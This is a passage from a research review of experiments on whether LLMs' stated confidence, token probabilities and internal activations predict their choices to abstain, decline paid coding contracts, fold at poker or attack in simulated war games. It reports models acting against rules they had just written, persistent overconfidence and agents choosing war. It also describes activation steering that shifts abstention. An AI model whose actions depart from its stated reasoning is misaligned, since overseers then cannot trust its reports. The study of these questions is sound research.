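The gap also doesn't show which measure predicts the decision best, because a measure can have a large gap simply by predicting outcomes badly. For someone who only wants to know whether the model will fight, the AUROC for the decision is the relevant figure.

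Two measures may also contain much the same information. To see what each one adds, the researcher fits several logistic regressions to the decisions, one for each combination of measures. These are called nested regressions, because the smaller ones use some of the predictors in the larger ones. A common measure of fit is McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ln L}{\ln L_0},$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the observed decisions under the regression, and $L_0$ is their likelihood if one knows only how often the model fights overall. Suppose $R^2$ is 0.20 with stated odds alone, 0.15 with token probabilities alone, and 0.25 with both. Adding the stated odds to the token probabilities raises it by 0.10, which is 40 percent of the total. Adding the token probabilities to the stated odds raises it by 0.05, or 20 percent. The remaining 40 percent is information that the two measures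 share. Pseudo-$R^2$ depends on how common the predicted event is, so these shares are comparable between decisions and outcomes but the totals aren't.

### Committing to an answer or withholding it

Kumaran used this approach in the abstention experiment. In the main part, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without reasoning first. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kumaran converted to four-option multiple choice, and from MMLU-Pro, which has harder science questions with ten options.

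After answering, each model rated its confidence in a separate request. It chose one of ten labels, ranging from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or in another request gave a number from 0 to 100. The model didn't see this rating when it was later asked to commit or abstain. That later request included a warning that some questions had no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

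The models abstained on 6 to 83 percent of questions, depending on the model and question set. In all eight combinations, they abstained more often when their answer was wrong, by 3 to 22 percentage points, so their decisions were somewhat sensible but far from perfect.

The gap for labelled confidence ranged from +0.05 to +0.26. For numerical confidence it ranged from −0.05 to +0.25. Token probabilities, after temperature scaling, had gaps between −0.06 and +0.14, with a median of +0.02. The AUROCs behind these gaps show where the difference comes from:

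| Model and questions | Labels: decision | Numbers: decision | Tokens: decision | Labels: correctness | Tokens: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
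| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Labelled confidence predicted the model's decision with an average AUROC of 0.74 over the eight rows, and token probabilities did so with 0.73. For correctness, labelled confidence averaged 0.59 and token probabilities about 0.70. The gap between predicting decisions and predicting correctness is larger for labelled confidence mainly because it is worse at predicting correctness.

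The format of the stated confidence mattered more. Numerical ratings predicted Qwen's decisions much better than labels or token probabilities did, but they were useless for Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where more than 98 percent of its ratings were 100. In every row, the better of the two formats did at least as well as the token probabilities. This comparison slightly favors stated confidence, because it picks the better format after seeing the results. A researcher who wants to predict these decisions could try both formats on a few contests and use the better one on the rest.

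Stated confidence plays a bigger role in the nested regressions, which show what each measure adds. For correctness, the token probabilities alone contributed between 42 and 87 percent of the explained variation, while stated confidence in either format typically added about 2 percent. For the decision, the measures shared a median of 45 percent of the explained variation. The more useful format of stated confidence added a median of 34 percent, and the token probabilities added 11 percent. GPT-4o on SimpleQA was an exception, with token probabilities adding more than either format.

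Removing the warning from the prompt changed how often the models abstained but had little effect on this pattern. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72 to 35 percent, but labelled confidence still had a larger gap than token probabilities in all eight combinations. In the running example, a similar warning about the dangers of fighting could make the model concede far more often without changing which contests it gives the highest odds of winning. The stated odds would still rank its decisions well, but a cut-off fitted without the warning would be wrong when the warning is present.

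Part of stated confidence's advantage over token probabilities may come from the similarity between its prompt and the decision prompt. Both show the model its earlier answer and ask it to judge that answer, while the token probabilities come from when it first answers. Kim and Kang found that the token probability of the same answer depends heavily on the prompt before it. A fairer test would show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probabilities of "true" and "false".

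### What stated confidence contains besides evidence

Kumaran's residual analysis tests whether the gap is only mechanical, as it could be if the model simply abstains whenever its confidence is low. It fits the straight line that best predicts stated confidence from the token probability, then subtracts the prediction:

$$e_i = \text{stated}_i - (a + b \cdot \text{token}_i).$$

The token probability is a proxy for the model's evidence about its answer. If stated confidence reflects only that evidence and noise, the remainder $e_i$ should predict neither correctness nor the decision.

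The part of labelled confidence not shared with the token probabilities still predicted abstention but not correctness. Its AUROC for abstention was above 0.5 in all eight combinations, from 0.54 for GPT-4o to 0.77 for Gemma 4, both on SimpleQA. Kumaran also removed from the token probabilities what they shared with labelled confidence. The remainder predicted correctness with a median AUROC of 0.69 and abstention with 0.63. The two remainders therefore predicted abstention about equally well, but only the one from token probabilities predicted correctness.

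In several combinations, the remainder of the stated confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Kumaran takes this as strong evidence that the remainder carries no extra information about correctness. But the subtraction could produce the reversal by itself. This could happen if both measures reflected a general readiness to commit, and the token probability also contained much better evidence about whether the answer is right. The shared readiness would make $b$ large, so subtracting $b$ times the token probability would remove more evidence of correctness than the stated confidence contained, leaving the remainder higher for wrong answers. The regressions don't have this problem, and they also show that stated confidence adds almost no information about correctness, so the main conclusion holds.

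In a contest, the stated odds may therefore partly reflect something like a readiness to fight, which is another reason not to correct them when predicting the model's decision.

### Models that reason first

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning turned on) and added two sets of very hard questions. The models' accuracy ranged from 7 to 94 percent. Labelled confidence had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

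Labelled confidence predicted the decision best for GPT-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.96. The only negative gap was for Kimi K2 Think on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions with free-form answers. The model rated nearly all its answers near the top of the scale, and its ratings predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.54.

In the seven combinations with token probabilities, stated confidence was clearly the better predictor of the decision. It typically accounted for 96 percent of the explained variation by itself. This partly reflects the saturation described earlier.

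These models could also see their earlier reasoning when they rated their confidence and when they decided. If the reasoning ended with doubts about the answer, those doubts could lower the rating and lead the model to abstain. The experiment is therefore a good guide to agents that can still see their reasoning when they decide. The stated odds would probably predict the decision less well if the agent had to reason about the contest again from scratch.

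### Changing the decision from inside the model

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Kumaran recorded Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining, and fitted a weighted sum of them, called a linear probe, to predict whether the model would later abstain. The probe predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Combining both formats of stated confidence with the token probabilities predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82. The activations therefore already contained something close to the decision, and stated confidence and token probabilities captured only part of it.

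Most of this information appeared after the model had answered. At the last word of the question, before the model had seen the options, the same kind of probe reached only 0.68. If the same is true in contests, a model's readiness to fight may be easier to predict once it has written a plan or an opening move.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran used activation steering, adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. Kumaran took the difference between the average activations for 100 answers with high stated confidence and 100 with low stated confidence, then removed the part it shared with a similar difference for token probabilities. This left a direction specific to stated confidence.

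Kumaran then added this direction to Gemma 4's activations at the moment of decision, on 200 other questions. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Pushing towards high confidence made it abstain less often, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15 percent of SimpleQA questions. The direction specific to token probabilities also changed the abstention rate, so both kinds of signal can affect the decision. Kumaran didn't run the test on Gemma 3, where the two original directions were too similar to separate cleanly.

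Steering changes the model's internal state, and Kumaran doesn't claim that the written confidence itself causes the decision. Both seem to depend on the same state, which is a reason to expect the stated odds to predict a decision even in a conversation that doesn't include them.

### An earlier test of what drives abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an earlier study by Kumaran and other researchers, showed the model each question again with "abstain" as a fifth option, instead of asking it to judge an answer it had already given. The main experiment used 1,000 SimpleQA questions and four models that answered without reasoning: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

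GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions. Its token probabilities from the first round, when it couldn't abstain, predicted these decisions far better than features of the questions did, so the model was not just abstaining on questions that looked hard. The pseudo-$R^2$ was 0.106 for token probability, 0.019 for the question's difficulty, 0.017 for its wording and topic, and 0.005 for how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text.

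Like the offer ladder, a regression of this kind gives a switching point, the confidence at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. The paper puts GPT-4o's at 77 percent. But its regression on confidence alone has coefficients of 2.746 and −4.871, which give a switching point of 2.746/4.871, or 56 percent. The higher figure comes from a regression that also includes difficulty, but difficulty adds so little that it is unlikely to explain the 21-point difference. Anyone using the figure as a threshold should recalculate it from the data.

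The researchers then steered Gemma 3. It abstained on 66.5 percent of the questions at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and on 7.0 percent at the strongest setting towards high confidence. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. This is less informative than it sounds, because the model picks whichever option has the highest probability, so lowering the probability of "abstain" nearly amounts to making the model abstain less. The researchers also built the steering direction partly from the probability of abstaining, so it may directly push the model towards that option. Kumaran's later experiment is more convincing on this point, because its steering direction came from activations recorded before abstaining was possible.

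In the last part of the study, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100 percent. This is close to telling a model to fight only if its chance of winning is above 0.65. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was roughly

$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6,$$

where $C$ is its confidence in percent, according to its token probabilities. With a threshold of 65, it needed a confidence of about 90 to answer even half the time. The coefficient on confidence was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

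Gemma almost never abstained with the original wording unless the threshold was very high, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100. A model can thus have the right threshold without applying it to the confidence researchers measure.

The earlier study calls token probability the dominant predictor of abstention, but that was in comparison with features of the question. When the researchers added stated confidence, each measure improved the prediction in all four models. The earlier study's results therefore need not conflict with the later study, which links abstention more closely to stated confidence.

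The form of the decision may account for the remaining difference in emphasis. When "abstain" is one of five options, as in the earlier experiment, the model decides whether to abstain in the same step as it chooses an answer, and the token probabilities come from that step. When the model judges an answer it has already given, as in the later experiment, the task is closer to rating its confidence. A contest could take the first form, with the model choosing between "attack", "defend" and "surrender", or the second, with the model drawing up a battle plan and then deciding whether to go ahead. If this explanation is right, token probabilities should predict the decision better in the first form than in the second. A researcher could test this by giving the same contests in both forms.

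### Contracts that cost money to fail

Withholding an answer has no stated penalty, but *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* gave models explicit payoffs. Its contract experiment offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for writing a short Python program. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing.

This is the same choice as in the running example, with different numbers. Accepting is like paying 1 dollar for a chance to win 2, and conceding pays nothing. The decision threshold for a model that maximizes its average profit is therefore (0 + 1)/2, or 0.50.

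The researchers took 271 tasks that all the original models could solve and 193 that none of them could. Nine contracts can each be solvable or unsolvable, which gives $2^9 = 512$ possible arrangements. The researchers used each arrangement once, with tasks drawn at random. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so they replaced the tasks that didn't fit those two models. Half of all contracts were solvable, so accepting everything and declining everything both gave an average profit of zero. Perfect judgement would earn an average of 0.50 dollars per contract.

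All the models overestimated their chances of success. Even at the ninth contract, after seeing their earlier failures, their average estimates were above one half. But their decisions differed greatly. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or the share of contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, while its average estimate had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. Its profit rose, although it didn't get better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

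Declining more contracts can raise profit even when discrimination stays the same. Suppose a model that once accepted every contract now accepts 70 percent of the solvable ones and 30 percent of the others. Its profit rises from zero to 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.20 dollars per contract offered. Its old estimates may have ranked the contracts just as well, but it wasn't using them to decline any.

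A fixed cut-off on stated odds can predict decisions poorly, as Sonnet 3.5 shows. Its estimates stayed well above 0.50, so the threshold rule would have predicted that it would keep accepting most contracts, and would have missed most of the change in its behaviour. In a series of contests, the cut-off may need refitting after every few defeats.

The prompt may have contributed to this split. It told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more judicious. A model can follow these instructions by declining more often without lowering its estimates.

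### Estimates and decisions in the same reply

The models gave their estimate and decision in a single line, with the percentage first, and all their earlier contracts, estimates and results were still in context. A fair comparison needs a fresh context, which this experiment lacked, so the agreement between estimates and decisions is probably inflated. The researchers had also turned off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before estimating its chance of solving it. As a result, the written percentage was the only new estimate the model had in its context when it decided.

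There are also other explanations for why the fitted cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. The researchers chose each cut-off to fit the same decisions it then predicted. They also used a separate cut-off for each level of wealth, from −8 to 8 dollars, and few sequences reach the extremes, so those cut-offs had few decisions to fit. If a model accepts 95 percent of its contracts, a cut-off of zero would also predict at least 95 percent of its decisions correctly, even though it ignores the estimates. A stronger test would fit the cut-offs on some sequences, test them on others, and compare the result with always predicting the more common decision.

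### From cut-offs to a utility function

The researchers used the cut-offs to work out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off $p_T(w)$, a model with wealth $w$ is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \bigl(1 - p_T(w)\bigr)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

where $u$ is its utility. Setting $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ fixes the scale, and the equation then gives the other values one at a time. If the cut-off at zero wealth is 0.80, for example, $u(-1)$ is −0.80/0.20, or −4. If it is also 0.80 at a wealth of 1, $u(2)$ is 1/0.80, or 1.25.

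For every model, the resulting utility rose with wealth, and the researchers treat this as part of the evidence that the decisions were approximately rational. But the method couldn't have given any other result. Rearranging the equation gives

$$\frac{u(w+1) - u(w)}{u(w) - u(w-1)} = \frac{1 - p_T(w)}{p_T(w)}.$$

The right-hand side is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so an extra dollar always adds utility. The evidence for rationality therefore comes from how consistently the models followed their cut-offs.

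The same equation implies that a model is risk-averse, with each dollar worth less to it than the one before, whenever its cut-off is above 0.50. All the models were estimated to be risk-averse, which means that the stated chance had to be better than even before they accepted.

Risk aversion is an unlikely explanation for a high cut-off at these stakes. If the cut-off were 0.80 at every level of wealth, each dollar would be worth a quarter as much to the model as the one before, and the eighth dollar would be worth about 1/16,000 of the first. It seems more likely that such a model overstates its chances and partly allows for this when it decides. A model that stated 0.80 whenever it acted on a belief of 0.50 would have the same cut-off without being risk-averse. Lotteries with known chances, as described for the offer ladder, would help distinguish the two explanations.

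Agreement was much weaker in Pal and colleagues' betting experiments, which used separate prompts. This may be because answers agree more when they are in the same reply, though the betting prompt also added a market price. Repeating the contract experiment, but asking for the estimate in a separate copy of the conversation, would show how much putting both answers in one reply increases agreement.

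### Giving up partway through

A model that can give up partway through a task needs an estimate of success that changes when the work goes badly. The paper that reports the contract experiment also tested ten models on 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one.

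The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' estimates became better at separating successes from failures over the first few steps, then worse than at the start. Confidence rose quickly on tasks the model eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on those it didn't. Most of the OpenAI models improved as they worked.

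If contests follow the same pattern, the best time to ask a Sonnet model whether to concede would be a few moves in. Later, it might be nearly as confident in a lost position as in a winning one. This part of the study gave the models no reason to stop early, so it can't show whether a falling estimate leads a model to give up.

The reviewing models that Kaddour and colleagues tested mostly became less confident during similar work, so a researcher might get a more useful warning by showing the record of play to a separate copy of the model. The copy's estimate could still be a poor guide to whether the playing model will concede.

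### What a reacting opponent adds

Both tasks let the model refuse, but contracts resemble contests more closely than abstention does. A contract has a stated prize and a stated cost, and its result depends on work the model hasn't done yet.

Neither task has an opponent who can respond to the decision. A programming problem doesn't become easier because the model has accepted the contract, whereas a rival may back down when it sees that the model is willing to fight. Suppose that in the running example there is a 20 percent chance that the rival gives up at once, leaving the model the whole prize at no cost. If $p$ is the model's chance of winning an actual fight, refusing the offer is worth

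$$0.20 \times 100 + 0.80 \times (100p - 10) = 12 + 80p.$$

This is more than 55 when $p$ is above about 0.54. A model that puts its chance at 0.60 should now refuse the offer, although the ordinary threshold of 0.65 predicts that it will accept.

The researcher can allow for this by asking separately for the chance that the rival backs down and the chance of winning if the rival doesn't. Without the first estimate, a model that is bluffing would seem to be acting against its own odds. In poker, where a player can win because everyone else folds, both estimates matter in almost every hand.

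## Folding in poker and going to war in simulated games

A poker player who faces a bet can concede by folding or stay in the hand by calling, which means matching the bet. Folding gives up the pot, which holds all the chips bet so far. Unlike a model that abstains or declines a contract, a player who folds gives the pot to a rival, who also chose the size of the bet.

### Pot odds

A player's equity is its chance of winning the pot if the hand runs to the end with no more betting. Suppose the pot holds $P$ chips, including the opponent's bet, and calling costs $C$. A player with equity $e$ that calls expects

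$$e(P + C) - C.$$

Folding is worth 0, because the player can't get back the chips it has already bet. Calling is therefore better when

$$e > \frac{C}{P + C}.$$

The right-hand side is the pot odds. It is the decision threshold from the first section, with a prize of $P + C$, a cost of $C$ and a payoff of zero for conceding.

In Texas Hold'em, each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Players bet before any shared cards are revealed, then again after the first three (the flop), the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river). Suppose a player holds two hearts, the shared cards include two more after the turn, and the player will win only if the river is a heart. Nine of the 46 cards it can't see are hearts, so its equity is about 0.20. If the pot is 100 chips and the opponent bets 50, the pot odds are 50/(150 + 50), or 0.25. That is higher than the player's equity, so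 it should fold, since a call would lose 11 chips on average. If the opponent bets only 20, the pot odds are 20/140, or 0.14, and a call gains 7 chips on average.

### Models that write out the calculation

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested whether models follow this kind of calculation when they write it out. Four copies of a model played Texas Hold'em against one another. Before each action, the model had to write its equity, the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The prompt supplied the rule, which was to fold if the equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

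Claude Haiku 4.5 made 2,032 decisions over 150 hands, and 1,928 of its replies had the required format. DeepSeek-Reasoner made 2,036 decisions over 200 hands, but only 62 percent of its replies were usable. For each decision, a program estimated the equity from 500 simulations and applied much the same rule to get a reference action.

Haiku chose the reference action 62.1 percent of the time. Wang sorted the mismatches by cause:

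| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches with a clear cause | 653 | 466 |
| Stated equity was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Equity was close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |
| Decision broke the rule the model had just written | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Such rule breaks as a share of all usable decisions | 11.3% | 3.1% |

The last row is a minimum because it leaves out rule breaks that matched the reference action or came with a bad equity estimate.

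In one case, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise, but Haiku called because of the hand's "marginal strength". In 99.5 percent of its 218 rule breaks, Haiku called, checked (passed without betting) or folded when the rule required a raise. Wang attributes this to risk aversion.

The rule may explain part of the pattern. When nobody has bet, the pot odds are zero, and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. That covers almost every hand, so a model has far more chances to be too passive than too aggressive. On average, Haiku's stated equity in these cases was 0.19 above the level that required a raise. An ordinary hand against three others has an equity of 0.25, or 0.20 above that level when nobody has bet. Raising so often is also poor poker, and some of Haiku's calls were probably better than the raises the rule required.

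The rule breaks still show that a model's stated equity doesn't fully determine its decision, but they are weaker evidence about conceding. A model that calls instead of raising is still competing for the pot, and Wang counts such calls together with checks and folds. Researchers could use the public decision logs to test how well the gap between stated equity and pot odds predicts folding alone.

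Wang also seated two ordinary copies of Haiku with two that were prompted to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand, and to raise whenever the rule required it, "even with a weak-looking hand". Over 150 hands, the ordinary copies broke the rule in 13.9 percent of their decisions and the other two in 6.8 percent. Their decisions matched the reference action 60.6 and 68.8 percent of the time, respectively. A short instruction can change how closely a model's decisions follow its stated odds.

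Giving the model the rule without asking for written reasoning didn't reliably help. In separate runs of 200 hands, Haiku matched the reference action 54.6 percent of the time with this short prompt and 61.0 percent when asked to think step by step. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 49.3 and 56.9 percent. DeepSeek showed no significant difference between prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the short prompt included the instruction to "call or raise" above the pot odds but no rule for choosing between them.

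Models almost always carried out a decision they had written on a labelled line. The action contradicted that line in 0.7 percent of cases for Haiku, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek and 1.8 percent for Flash-Lite. When a program guessed the decision from the model's free text, the apparent contradiction rate was 26.4 percent for Haiku and 22.0 percent for Flash-Lite, because the text often mentioned several possible actions and the program picked the wrong one. Researchers comparing decisions with actions should therefore ask for the decision in a fixed format.

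### Errors in the equity estimates

Haiku's stated equity was within 0.15 of the simulated value in 68.8 percent of decisions, and DeepSeek's in 64.2 percent. An error of 0.15 is large for this purpose, since the equity in the worked hand was only 0.05 below the pot odds.

About four-fifths of DeepSeek's larger errors were underestimates, whereas the debating models overestimated their chances. Some of these low estimates may have been sensible. If the simulations gave the opponents random cards, they ignored the information in the opponents' bets. Suppose half of the hands an opponent could hold would beat the player's. If the opponent bets with 80 percent of those hands and 20 percent of the others, the player's chance of winning after seeing a bet is

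$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.20.$$

At pot odds of 0.25, the player should now fold, although its chance before the bet was 0.50.

Language models may often skip this step. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), from a company that sells poker software, reports that models don't seem to account for the range of hands they and their opponents could hold. It also reports that they sometimes misread their own cards, usually before the flop, and that the error then affects the rest of the hand. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o called a king and a ten weak and favored folding, although the hand had about 60 percent equity.

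Prompting can bring out some reasoning about ranges. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) told models to think about ranges instead of exact cards. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 listed the pairs, high cards and unfinished flushes that its opponent might hold, then chose a bet that weaker hands might call.

### Beliefs about the opponent's cards

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested how well models update their beliefs after an opponent acts, and whether the models then act on those beliefs. They used five small games, including two simplified forms of poker. In these games, a program can calculate the correct probabilities for what the opponent is hiding, assuming the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, which no rival can exploit. Three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters chose an action and, in a separate request that didn't show their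 choice, gave probabilities for the opponent's hidden cards or other hidden information.

The researchers measured the distance between the stated probabilities $b$ and the correct ones $\mu$ as

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |b(x) - \mu(x)|,$$

which is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The average was between 0.25 and 0.29 for the three models. A player that never updated its initial probabilities would have been closer, at 0.17 to 0.23.

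The models' actions were the best response to their stated beliefs 39 to 53 percent of the time, while random actions would have been 36 to 38 percent of the time. One reason for the low agreement is that some models' actions often didn't depend on their situation. When the software always picked the most probable token, OLMo 2 made the same choice in Kuhn poker, which has one hidden card, whatever card it held. In the games where a model's actions mostly did depend on its situation, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen2.5, 17 points above for Mistral Nemo and 4 points below for OLMo 2.

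The prompts may have caused some of the mismatch. The belief prompt described an opponent that couldn't be exploited, while the action prompt said nothing about the opponent's skill. The models were also small and didn't reason before answering. Smolin and Wilder found much closer agreement in stronger models, so these results are a poor guide to today's leading models.

### Winning by making the opponent fold

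A bet can win even if the player would lose when called. Suppose a player bets $B$ into a pot of $P$, the opponent folds with probability $f$, and the player has equity $e$ if the opponent calls. With no later betting, the bet is worth

$$fP + (1-f)\bigl[e(P + 2B) - B\bigr].$$

If $e$ is 0, the bet still makes money when $f$ is above $B/(P+B)$.

In a *Poker Arena* hand, Grok 4 held an ace and an eight with no pair after the turn. It had called its hand "air" on the flop, but it then bet 105 into a pot of 155 because it expected a cautious opponent to fold to repeated bets. DeepSeek V3.1 folded. Even if Grok was certain to lose when called, the bet made sense if it put the chance of a fold above 105/260, or 40 percent. A researcher who knew only that Grok rated its hand as weak would have expected it to give up.

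Grok had the better hand. DeepSeek held a king and a jack, also without a pair, and only six of the 44 unseen cards would have put it ahead. Grok's low assessment of its hand poorly predicted both who was winning and what Grok would do.

A player may need a separate estimate for each opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 once justified a large raise by saying that Grok might fold and that Claude would have about 40 percent equity if Grok didn't. Grok folded, but GPT-5.4, which had only called until then, bet all its chips.

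### How later rounds change the price

Pot odds compare the chance of winning with the cost of the current call, but a player may have to pay again to see the remaining cards. Take the player with four hearts again, this time after the flop. Its chance of getting a fifth heart on the turn or river is

$$1 - \frac{38}{47} \times \frac{37}{46} = 0.35.$$

The pot is 100 and the opponent bets 50, so the pot odds are 0.25 and a call seems to be worth 20.

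But suppose the opponent will bet 100 on the turn. The pot odds will again be 0.25, and a player that still needs a heart will have only a 0.20 chance of getting one, so it will have to fold. The first call therefore lets the player see only one more card, with a 9/47 chance of a heart, and loses 12 chips on average. The call becomes profitable if later betting wins the player more than about 61 extra chips on average when a heart comes on the turn.

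*PokerSkill* (2026) reports that models can fail to plan for this even when given guidance on how much to bet in each round. The bets on the flop and turn may each be sound, but together they can leave the player unable to continue when the opponent raises on the river.

If a researcher asks a model only for its chance of having the best hand at the end, the threshold rule may predict the wrong decision even when the estimate is correct. The researcher should also ask how likely the opponent is to fold and how much more the model expects to pay or win in later rounds.

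### When good players choose at random

Even a complete set of accurate estimates may not predict an individual decision. Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* that good players sometimes bet weak hands and check stronger ones so that opponents can't read their cards from their bets. When an equilibrium strategy mixes two actions, both have the same expected value.

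Suppose an opponent bets 50 into a pot of 100 on the river, and a quarter of such bets are bluffs. A player whose hand beats only a bluff has a 0.25 chance of winning, which equals the pot odds, so calling and folding both have an expected value of 0. If the player always folds, the opponent can profit by bluffing more. A bluff gains 100 when the player folds and loses 50 when the player calls, so the player has to call two-thirds of the time to remove that profit. Because the win probability is 0.25 in every such hand, measuring it can't predict whether the player will call or fold in a particular one.

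An offer ladder could also mislead here. If the player called two-thirds of the time, a researcher might conclude that it put its chance of winning above the threshold, when it was exactly at the threshold and had a good reason to randomise.

### How readily different models fold

Models differ greatly in how often they concede. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 900,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em. The software dealt each sequence of hands twice, swapping the players' cards the second time, to reduce the effect of luck. When the first player raised before the flop, GPT-5.2 folded 7.6 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 43.8 percent. Every model had instructions to maximise its expected value.

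GPT-5.2 won the most and Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost money, but models that folded less didn't always do better. GPT-5 mini folded 20.8 percent of the time and lost by far the most, while Claude Opus 4.5 folded 22.8 percent and made a profit. These statistics don't include the models' equity estimates, so they can't show whether a model that folded often underestimated its chance of winning or just played cautiously.

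Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, seated six copies of the same model at a poker table. Each copy won about a sixth of the hands, whichever model was playing. GPT-5.4 chose to enter about 45 percent of hands, while the most cautious model chose to enter about 18 percent. Different estimates of the chance of winning or different attitudes to risk could explain that gap, but a difference in the true chance of winning can't.

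The researchers then raised the larger forced bet from 10 chips to as much as 200, while each player still started with 1,000. Most models entered fewer hands. When all the forced bets rise in proportion, the pot odds for a simple call stay the same, but the call risks more of the player's chips. A cut-off fitted at one level of stakes may therefore fail at another, even if the model's equity estimates don't change.

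### Simulated wars without odds of winning

The war game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* involves conflict but has no chance of winning. The agents' choices completely determine the result. The prompt ranks the outcomes for each agent without giving them numbers:

1. The agent attacks and the other does nothing.
2. Both do nothing.
3. Both attack.
4. The agent does nothing and the other attacks.

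Each of four models played 20 games in each of four conditions, 320 in total. In the baseline, two agents play without knowing how many periods there will be. The other conditions add a third agent, reveal that there are exactly 10 periods, or let the agents send public messages. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war.

| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
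|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All games | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

The belief that matters in this game is the chance $q$ that the other agent attacks. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0. In a single period, attacking earns 1 more than doing nothing, whatever the other agent does, so restraint makes sense only for the sake of future peace. If that future is worth $W$, doing nothing is better when

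$$(1-q)(2 + W) > 3(1-q) + q, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{W-1}{W}$$

for $W$ above 1. At $W = 4$, an agent should hold back if it puts the chance of an attack below 0.75.

Agents lose this reason for restraint when they know which period is the last. Both should attack in the tenth period because no period follows it. That leaves no future peace to protect in the ninth, so they should attack then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period back to the first. All 80 games in which the agents knew the end led to war, 60 of them in the first period. Games in every condition had a maximum of 10 periods, so the conditions differed only in what the agents knew.

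A larger share of agents attacked in the games with three agents (149 of 240, or 62 percent) than in the baseline (79 of 160, or 49 percent). The third agent could also make war more common simply by adding a potential attacker.

The effect of messages is harder to explain as reassurance. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period onward, but almost all the wars in both conditions began in the first. First-period wars still fell from 51 in the baseline to 33 with messages, so the prospect of communicating, or just the mention of it in the prompt, must have changed the agents' choices.

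Each agent returned an action, a message and its reasoning. The prompt included no question about the agent's chance of winning or of being attacked, so the experiment can't show which measure of belief best predicts a decision to fight. It does show that the number of rivals, knowing when the game will end and being able to send messages can all change that decision.

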